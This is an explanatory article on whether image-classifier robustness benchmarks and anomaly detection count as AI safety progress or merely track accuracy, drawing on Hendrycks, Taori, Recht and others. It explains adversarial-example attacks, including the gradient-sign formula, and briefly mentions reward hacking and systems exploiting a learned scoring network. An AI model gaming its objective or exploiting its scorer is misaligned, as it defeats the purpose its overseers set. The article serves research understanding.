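# Did progress on robustness benchmarks make AI safer, or only more capable?

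## What robustness benchmarks measure and why they were called safety research

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a trained machine learning model performs on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. Most well-known ones test image classifiers, which give a photograph one label from a fixed list. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers presented several kinds of these tests as AI safety research. The tests used images that were damaged, unusually hard, of unfamiliar kinds, or altered by an attacker. Many of the scores also rise when a model simply becomes a better classifier, so it is disputed how much of the improvement counts as progress on safety.

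### Standard accuracy and distribution shift

Researchers usually judge a classifier by testing it on labelled data held back from training. Standard accuracy is the share of correct labels on test data from the same source as the training data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes, a model that correctly labels 800 of 1,000 held-back photographs has a standard accuracy of 80%.

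Models in use often receive data that differs from their training data, which is called a distribution shift. Suppose the same classifier is installed in an outdoor camera, and in fog it labels only 500 of 1,000 pictures correctly. Its standard accuracy is still 80%, but its accuracy under this shift is 50%.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set two goals for a model whose inputs differ from its training data. The model should still perform well much of the time, and it should signal when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or hand the case to a person. In the paper's example, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its wrong transcriptions.

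### Four kinds of test

The easiest shift to produce is damage to the image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions in all. Researchers are supposed to use these images only for testing, so that the score reflects performance on unfamiliar damage.

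For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. They also define a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images from its error rate at each severity.

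The two scores can lead to different conclusions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean images and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of images at the five levels of fog, while a newer network misclassifies 20% of clean images and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% in fog. The newer network's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%, which looks like a large gain in robustness. But fog raises both networks' error rates by the same amount, from 10 points at the mildest level to 50 at the worst. The newer network's lower error in fog therefore comes entirely from its lower error on clean images, and its relative corruption error is 150/150, or 100%.

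For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected unaltered photographs that cause classifiers to fail. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on them. They discarded any picture that either version labelled correctly on any of ten crops, or for which either version gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then thinned out pictures that repeated the same mistake and checked the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, of which 8,925 remained after the filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 were kept. The final dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. Some of the failures come from backgrounds, as when a classifier associates hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Others are stranger, such as classifiers labelling pictures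 of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

People can still do the task. The team estimated its graduate students' accuracy at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scored about 2%. Because the set consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, a score on it measures how many of those errors another model shares, not how often that model would fail in ordinary use.

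Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection deals with inputs that fit none of a model's labels, where the right response is a warning. The pictures in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, by contrast, all have a correct label available. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). In one of their experiments, a network with ten labels for everyday objects and animals received its normal test images mixed with pictures of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Their detector, which needs no extra training, treats the largest probability as the model's confidence and flags inputs where it is low. This confidence means little as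 an absolute number, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%. But it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on familiar ones, which is often enough to rank them.

The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector gives a random anomalous input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. For example, a classifier might be 90%, 80% and 60% confident on three normal images and 70% and 40% confident on two anomalous ones. A detector that treats lower confidence as a sign of an anomaly ranks the 40% image as more anomalous than all three normal images, and the 70% image as more anomalous than two of them. It therefore gets five of the six pairs of one anomalous and one normal image right, and its AUROC is 83%.

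Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, but it does not account for how rare anomalies are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a second measure. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs raises about 55 false alarms for every anomaly it catches, yet its AUROC can still be above 90%.

In adversarial perturbation, an opponent chooses the change to the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had a computer search for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. One set of altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a human eye, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". Random damage is much less effective. A classifier still got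 51% of handwritten digits right when noise had made them hardly readable, while far smaller changes found by the search reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a faster method and an explanation. Their attack computes, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), and then moves each pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

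x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The explanation is that small changes to many pixels add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. With ε at 0.01 and m at 0.1, the shift is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 100 for 100,000 inputs, though no input changes by more than 0.01. Their best-known picture, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too small to see. Networks are still vulnerable to such changes, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyzes the problem theoretically.

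Scores on ImageNet-C and scores for adversarial robustness measure different things. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the first as a classifier's average-case performance on common corruptions, and the second as its worst-case performance on small changes tailored to it.

### How the tests came to count as safety research

A network that mislabels a panda does no harm, so the case for treating robustness as a safety problem rested on what could happen once people relied on such models for important decisions. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems, and listed five related research problems: robustness to distributional shift, side effects, reward hacking (a high score on the stated objective by a route that defeats its purpose), the supervision of systems whose work takes a lot of time or money to check,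 and safe exploration. They illustrated all five with an imaginary cleaning robot. Under distributional shift, it might use harsh chemicals in an office because they had worked on factory floors, or try to wash the office pets with soap.

The main concern about distribution shift in *Concrete Problems* was silent failure. A medical classifier that gives the wrong diagnosis with high confidence does not prompt anyone to check it. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited the paper a few months later, when they wrote that estimating when a model is in error is of great concern to AI safety. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich recommended ImageNet-C as a way to see which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications.

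Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made the case most fully in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and placed OOD detection under monitoring. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds this agenda broader than the one from 2016 because it includes monitoring and the setting in which people use a system. The 2021 paper gave four main reasons for the kind of work that the benchmarks represent.

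- **Rare events.** Even a stop sign has a long tail of odd cases: tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Companies have an incentive to make systems partly robust, but little incentive to prepare them for events outside past experience.
- **Unknown hazards.** Nobody can list every hazard in advance. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can warn an operator or trigger a fail-safe, and it may also catch new kinds of misuse.
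- **Adversaries.** If a neural network screens for malware or intruders, its opponents will change their behaviour until they get past it.
- **Learned objectives.** Developers sometimes train one network to score behaviour and then train a second system to maximise that score. Any input that the scoring network rates too highly becomes a target for the second system, much as an attacker's search finds the flaws in an image classifier. An adversary is then present even if no person wishes any harm.

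The benchmarks serve some of these reasons better than others. For rare events, benchmark accuracy is far below the reliability needed. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in "nines", k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so that 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. A model that improves from 50% to 80% on a corruption benchmark has gone from 0.3 nines to 0.7. The causes of a classifier's failures on one in five foggy pictures may or may not be the same as the causes of a car's failure on one in ten thousand trips. The argument from learned objectives concerns networks that score behaviour, so results on photographs are relevant only if the defences also work on those networks. As for adversaries, the 2021 agenda itself warned against too much attention to invisible changes, because malware doesn't need to resemble a particular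 harmless program.

By 2022 the classification was settled enough for Hendrycks to organise his Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, around it. Hendrycks (2022) divided his research into reliability and alignment, and described robustness as "withstanding change" and anomaly detection as "detecting change". The reliability chapter contains seven papers, including *Natural Adversarial Examples*, and the alignment chapter contains two. In the same year, Hendrycks and Mazeika fitted the scheme to a formula from general risk analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. In their account, robustness reduces vulnerability and monitoring reduces exposure.

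### Differential progress

All of this shows why a robust model would be safer than an otherwise identical fragile one. Whether robustness research makes the world safer is a separate question that depends on what would have happened without the research. The idea behind that comparison predates all of these benchmarks. In a 2002 article on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of the rest. He thought the order in which technologies arrive could matter a great deal. For example, it would be better to have defences against nanotechnology in place before its offensive uses became widely available.

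In machine learning, the comparison is between a safety property and general capabilities, meaning broad task competence. Researchers usually measure general capabilities by ImageNet accuracy for image models and by a combined score over many benchmarks for language models. Differential safety progress is any improvement in the safety property beyond what gains in general capabilities would have brought anyway. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika included a version of this test in their advice to safety researchers.

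The earlier papers hint at the difficulty. The 2021 agenda said it would focus on cases where "greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety", yet it also observed that data and parameter count largely determine the performance of many systems, and companies were increasing both for commercial reasons. Hendrycks recommended data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, because it improved both accuracy and reliability. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that a speech recogniser whose confidence could be trusted on unfamiliar audio would have obvious practical value, which is a reason to expect that someone would build it anyway.

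If a better classifier scores higher on all four kinds of test, it is unclear what safety research has added. The newer network in the fog example is a safer choice for a car than AlexNet, but its designers could have produced it by working on ordinary accuracy alone.

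## The 2022 proposal to judge safety work by what it adds beyond capability

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to tell these gains apart. They argued that anyone who presents a method as safety research should measure its effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. Their paper is about existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, but the proposal applies to any safety metric. Their recurring example is anomaly detection, also called OOD detection.

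### The argument

The proposal starts from the premise that gains in general capabilities can both help and harm safety. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also more easily act destructively or help a malicious user.

Safety metrics and general capabilities also tend to rise together. Pretraining a model on a large general dataset before training it for a particular task makes it more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and anomaly detection. Self-supervised learning has the same effects. In this technique, a model learns from unlabelled data by solving puzzles made from the data, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated. Researchers developed both techniques mainly to make models more capable, and the safety benefits were accidental.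 Hendrycks and Mazeika had helped write two 2019 papers that reported these benefits, and in 2022 they cited the results as examples of capabilities research that happens to help safety.

Work meant to improve safety can also improve capabilities. Developers often train language models on people's preferences between answers, and some describe this as teaching the models human values. But users prefer smarter models, so the training can also make a model better at summarising, answering questions and writing code. Work on truthfulness can have the same effect, because truthfulness combines accuracy, honesty and calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Raising accuracy is ordinary capabilities research, so the paper recommends that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty.

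Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work. To reveal such side effects, they ask researchers to measure both the change in the safety metric, such as AUROC or accuracy under attack, and the change in a measure of general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or an agent's score in Atari video games.

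This reasoning contains two objections to a method that improves safety only by improving capability. The first is that the method adds nothing, since ordinary research would have brought the same gain, and this applies to any classifier, including one that reads road signs. The second is that the extra capability may do harm, which is much harder to apply to image benchmarks. A classifier that is right 80% of the time instead of 76% can't do any new kind of damage. The gain is dangerous only if the technique behind it also improves far more powerful systems, and the paper offers no evidence of this for ImageNet accuracy.

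### Improving the balance or avoiding externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the choice with three models. A researcher starts from model A. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capabilities. Model C improves on both, but its balance between them is no better than A's. The table below gives the three models invented numbers and adds a fourth, model D. Ordinary classifiers are assumed to lie on a straight line, with AUROC rising by 0.45 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy.

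| Model | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC | AUROC of an ordinary classifier with that accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 76% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 0 |
| B | 76% | 82% | 77.2% | 4.8 points |
| C | 80% | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| D | 80% | 85% | 79% | 6 points |

Model C detects anomalies better than model A, but no better than any other classifier that is right 80% of the time. Model B is the kind of result that Hendrycks and Mazeika want. They suggest that researchers, "so to speak, improve a safety-capabilities ratio", and that more cautious researchers avoid capabilities externalities altogether. These two pieces of advice can conflict. Model D has the largest gain beyond the line, so it improves the ratio, but it also adds four points of accuracy, which violates the stricter advice.

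The paper gives no formula for the ratio, and simply dividing AUROC by accuracy would be misleading. Model A's ratio is 1.02. If someone damaged the model so that its accuracy fell to 60% while its AUROC stayed at 77.2%, the ratio would rise to 1.29, though the model would be no safer. Distance from the line has the same flaw, because the damaged model would be 7.2 points above the AUROC predicted from its new accuracy. Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately is more informative than reporting either the ratio or the distance.

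Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to three objections. Some researchers believe they must advance capabilities to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build more capable systems and then study those. Others believe that their own organisation has the purest motives and should race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika find it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and think that even if someone could, spending the resources on safety research might reduce risk more. The last objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier. They partly accept this and say the field should guard against it in future.

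The reply to the first objection also weakens the case for the stricter rule. If the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway, a robustness paper that adds one point of ImageNet accuracy does very little to speed up the arrival of powerful systems. The side effect on capabilities matters more when a safety team discovers something others would not have found for years.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned that a "safety vs. capabilities" framing is counterproductive. They saw capabilities as neither good nor bad in themselves and expected humanity to need them eventually to reach its full potential. They wanted safety and capabilities researchers to collaborate, as security engineers do with other software engineers.

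### The plot of accuracy against anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the ImageNet accuracy of various models against their anomaly detection scores, as evidence that the balance between safety and capability can improve. More accurate models generally detect anomalies better. A method that only raises capability moves a model along this trend, while a safety method can lift it above the trend. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that researchers can improve anomaly detection without substantially raising general capability.

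Hendrycks and his co-author make a stronger claim in the fifth essay of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 online series that is a companion to the paper. They write that extrapolating accuracy to 100% "does not come close to solving anomaly detection", even in simple settings without an adversary. If the trend in the plot continues in a straight line, it reaches an AUROC of only about 88% at 100% accuracy. Given one anomalous and one normal image, a detector at that level would still rank them in the wrong order about one time in eight. If the extrapolation is right, more accurate classifiers will never be enough, and researchers will have to improve anomaly detection at a given level of accuracy.

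The straight line only weakly supports that conclusion. Neither the paper's text nor the caption names the anomaly dataset or the methods behind the points, and both affect the height of the line. Harder anomalies, for example, lower every model's score. If all the ordinary models used the same detector, such as the largest softmax probability, 88% may be the limit of that detector rather than of accurate classifiers in general.

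The straight line is also only one of several curves that could fit the same models. The invented line in the table runs from 70% AUROC at 60% accuracy to 79% at 80%, and so it too reaches 88% at 100%. But AUROC and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and for such quantities statisticians often use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that stretches out the region near the limit. A straight line through the same two points on that scale gives these predictions:

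| ImageNet accuracy | AUROC, straight line | AUROC, straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 79% |
| 90% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| 99% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| approaching 100% | approaching 88% | approaching 100% |

The two curves disagree about whether accuracy can ever bring near-perfect detection. But at 90% accuracy their predictions differ by little more than a point, which would be hard to see among scattered results from real models, so results from models well short of 100% accuracy cannot show which curve is right.

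Even if the ceiling at 88% were real, it would limit only what ImageNet accuracy predicts. A model that labelled every ImageNet photograph correctly could still become more capable, for example by learning thousands of other kinds of object, and that might make it better at noticing unfamiliar ones.

The more modest conclusion that differential progress is possible does not require the extrapolation, because a single method well above the trend is enough to show that something besides accuracy affects detection. The method's usefulness depends on details the plot leaves out, such as whether it needs extra data or computing power and whether it works on other kinds of anomalies.

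Comparing models also misses any effect a benchmark has on the research field. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that good benchmarks make a research goal concrete and draw many people to it. Work on anomaly detection for deep learning began early, and they believe its techniques are more mature as a result. They suggest that in a future crisis the methods might be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require. If so, a benchmark could make AI safer by making a useful tool available several years sooner, even if more capable models would eventually have scored just as well without it. The paper provides no evidence of how the field would have developed without the benchmarks.

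### Verdicts on each research area

The fifth essay covers whether general progress in capabilities improves each of the main areas of safety research, and whether work in each area improves capabilities. The answers are mostly judgements by researchers who worked in these areas, with few figures.

Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that adversarial robustness is "barely helped by upstream capabilities", meaning advances in the general models that others build on. No model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits. They also judged that work on robustness does little to improve general capabilities. Nearly all defences for image models failed to improve accuracy on clean images, and adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, reduced it dramatically. They made an exception for text, where examples that people write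 by hand to trick a model do seem to improve general capabilities.

The loss of accuracy keeps externalities low, but it also discourages people from using the defence. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most image classifiers in practical use are trained without adversarial training because it lowers accuracy, makes training less efficient and is harder to implement. A method can therefore do well on both of the paper's measurements and still have little effect on safety because few people use it, at least until someone reduces these drawbacks.

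General progress helps OOD detection somewhat, although some popular techniques make it worse, such as mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images and their labels. Work on detection, however, rarely improves capabilities. Most of it looks for a better way to calculate an anomaly score from a finished model, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Other researchers change what a model learns so that anomalies stand out more, but Hendrycks and his co-author thought these changes did little to make models more generally capable. They also considered detecting image anomalies one of the hardest problems in image understanding, with even slower progress than adversarial robustness, perhaps because fewer people worked on it.

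Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection shows why the two questions need separate evidence. Detection scores can rise with accuracy across models even if detection research has never made a model more accurate. Such a correlation suggests that general progress would have brought some of the improvement in detection anyway, but it does not show that the research made models more capable as a side effect or that it added nothing of its own.

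Calibration received a similar verdict, along with a warning about how researchers measure it. Many methods adjust the stated confidence of a fixed model and leave its accuracy alone. But a common score, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores

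0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the improvement comes entirely from accuracy. The uncorrected error on ImageNet-C can also fall just because a model is more accurate overall. Hendrycks and his co-author advise researchers to use measures such as the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy directly and would be zero for both models.

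The 2022 proposal does not separately assess work on image corruptions and unusual photographs, the subjects of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and Mazeika define robustness as withstanding adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events, but their table of research problems lists only adversarial robustness under it. The essay doesn't assess the other kinds separately either, and says only that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily bring high robustness. Its example is Tesla, which had petabytes of data for its task but had not solved it. This shows that the data had not been enough by 2022, but not how much less reliable the cars would have been without it.

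### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their proposal into a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers can attach to a paper. Six of its 15 questions concern capabilities. Two of them require written answers: how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and how it might hasten capabilities or existential risks. The other four are boxes to tick if the answer is yes:

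- Does the work make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals such as classification, prediction, efficiency, reasoning or self-supervised learning?
- In people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does the work advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of advancing them?

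According to the instructions, no single answer is decisive. A technique that raised ImageNet-C scores by improving classification in general would tick at least the second and fourth boxes.

The paper includes five completed sheets. In the sheet on adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the method improves the balance between safety and capabilities because it makes models more secure while lowering their accuracy on clean images. They acknowledge that other researchers had used it to improve the overall performance of language models, but they consider this a one-off with little room for further gains. Another sheet covers Outlier Exposure, a method they had developed with Dietterich, which trains a detector on varied real outliers so that it learns to flag kinds of outliers it has never seen. They expect it to have little effect on capabilities, though they see some chance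 that anomaly detection will improve active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label for it.

None of the five sheets includes a figure for the change in general capabilities, and no question on the form calls for one, although measuring that change was one of the paper's two practical recommendations. Researchers can complete the form by argument alone, as Hou and Green (2023) did for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, a paper about how individuals, organisations, nations and the world as a whole might align their values. They had no model to test, so they answered the main question on capabilities by explaining that their framework puts safety in its social context first. Robustness benchmarks allow a stricter check, because researchers can compare classifiers' standard accuracy with their robustness scores across many models.

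## Comparisons across models: accuracy under shift and ordinary accuracy

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a small comparison of this kind when they introduced ImageNet-C in 2019. Later groups repeated it with thousands of classifiers and many other shifts. On most of those shifts, a model's standard accuracy closely predicts its shifted accuracy. The exceptions include some of the failures that safety researchers worry about most.

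### ImageNet-C's two scores

Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E₀ its error rate on clean images. A(s, c) and A₀ are the same quantities for AlexNet. The corruption error and its relative version are

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E₀] / Σₛ [A(s, c) − A₀]

Each sum runs over the five severities, and both scores are 100% for AlexNet by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich report these values for other networks:

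| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The mean corruption error fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative score got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

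The relative score penalizes accurate networks because they have more accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to an average of 11.4%, a loss of 45 points. The published scores imply that ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 29%, a loss of 47 points, so its relative error is 104%. Yet ResNet-50 keeps 38% of its original accuracy, while AlexNet keeps only 20%. ResNet-50 is therefore less robust by points lost but more robust by share of accuracy kept, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

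DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but does better on both corruption scores, so accuracy on clean images does not fully determine robustness to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute the gains in the last three rows of the table to larger networks and to designs that combine features from many layers. These were general-purpose classifiers, and the main evidence for their quality had been a small drop in ImageNet error. Ordinary capabilities research can therefore improve robustness by more than accuracy predicts. Hendrycks and Dietterich also suggest that corruption robustness may be a better measure of progress in representation learning than clean accuracy.

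### A new test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied a much milder shift. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade, so the team tested whether the reported accuracies would hold on new ones. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, using a similar upload period and the original labelling instructions. They also built a smaller new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

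Every model did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and two straight lines summarise the results well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the original test brought more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues took this as evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, in which years of tuning would have brought diminishing gains on new images.

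The researchers suspected that the new images were slightly harder, and traced much of the difference to a small detail of how they were collected. Paid workers had picked the photographs that showed a given class from grids of candidates. When the team built a test set from the photographs picked by the most workers, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they instead used photographs that workers picked about as often as the original images, average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test.

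They also offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

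Undoing Φ, which statisticians call the probit transform, leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1). This rises in a straight line with skill on any test set, so the transformed accuracies on two test sets also form a straight line when plotted against each other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's transformed accuracy drops by the same amount. With an invented drop of 0.5, the accuracies change like this:

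| Original accuracy | New accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 98% | 94% | 4 points |

In this model, the gap between standard and shifted accuracy shrinks from 19 points to 4 as skill rises, even though robustness does not exist as a separate property. Recht and colleagues say that the model should not be taken as the true explanation, but it shows that a shrinking gap is not by itself a sign of progress on robustness.

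### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the trend into a baseline. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 whose developers had tried to make them more robust, and 30 that had learned from much more data. The team fitted a curve β to the standard models, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and predicted shifted accuracy:

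ρ = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

Suppose ordinary classifiers always lose 20 points of accuracy in fog, so one that gets 70% of clear pictures right gets 50% of foggy pictures right. One research group changes how this classifier learns and raises its accuracy in fog to 55%, with no change on clear pictures. Its effective robustness is 55 − 50 = 5 points. Another group builds a better general classifier, which scores 80% on clear pictures and 60% in fog. Its accuracy in fog is 10 points higher than the original classifier's, but the trend predicts exactly that, so its effective robustness is zero. The second group's classifier is the better choice for someone who needs a camera today, but the first group's work is the better candidate for differential safety progress, especially as its method might also improve the second group's classifier.

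A model can also rise above the trend by losing standard accuracy, so Taori and colleagues report how much its shifted accuracy changes compared with the same model without the robustness method. They call this relative robustness, though it is unrelated to ImageNet-C's relative score. In one of their tests, a model must correctly label every frame in a short stretch of video whose frames look nearly identical. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend on this test, but those built on ResNet-50 scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50.

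Four of the shifts came from photographs or video frames that other researchers had collected separately from ImageNet. The trend fit almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, the new test set made by Recht and colleagues, with an r² (the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the trend accounts for) of 1.00. The r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two sets of video frames. Most methods intended to increase robustness left models on or near the trend.

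The main exceptions were trained on much larger datasets, and even their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend, one trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above it, and one trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. Training on a subset of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second of the images, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. It therefore seems that adding images of the same kind only moves a model along the trend, and that raising it above the trend requires different images.

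Taori and colleagues also checked whether robustness to artificial damage carries over to unaltered photographs. Many models intended to be robust were well above the trend for image corruptions. But effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. These weak correlations undermine the use of an average ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness. Robustness to corruptions can still be useful, since a self-driving car needs a classifier that works in fog. Combining two kinds of data augmentation also put models 11.2 points above the trend on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

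Plotted against ImageNet accuracy, accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a bent curve rather than a straight line. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above that level, every extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The curve bends because the set contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so slightly better networks improve on it quickly. A gain of five points or less in ImageNet accuracy would be enough to predict a jump from 5% to 45% on ImageNet-A, which could be mistaken for a breakthrough in robustness.

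### How widely the trend holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison beyond ImageNet, with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracies on the probit scale and measured how well a straight line fitted. The table gives some of their results:

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeat of the dataset (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
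| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, with pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

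The models ranged from modern networks to much older methods, such as giving each picture the label of its nearest match in the training data. The team also varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10. Training for longer, using more images from the same source and changing a model's size or settings all moved models along the same line. These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the researchers made the changes themselves.

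Under some shifts, ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on the shifted data. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in microscope images of breast tissue from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with an ordinary accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The relationship was also weak when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, with an R² of 0.44. When the team gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to vary together, R² rose to 0.93.

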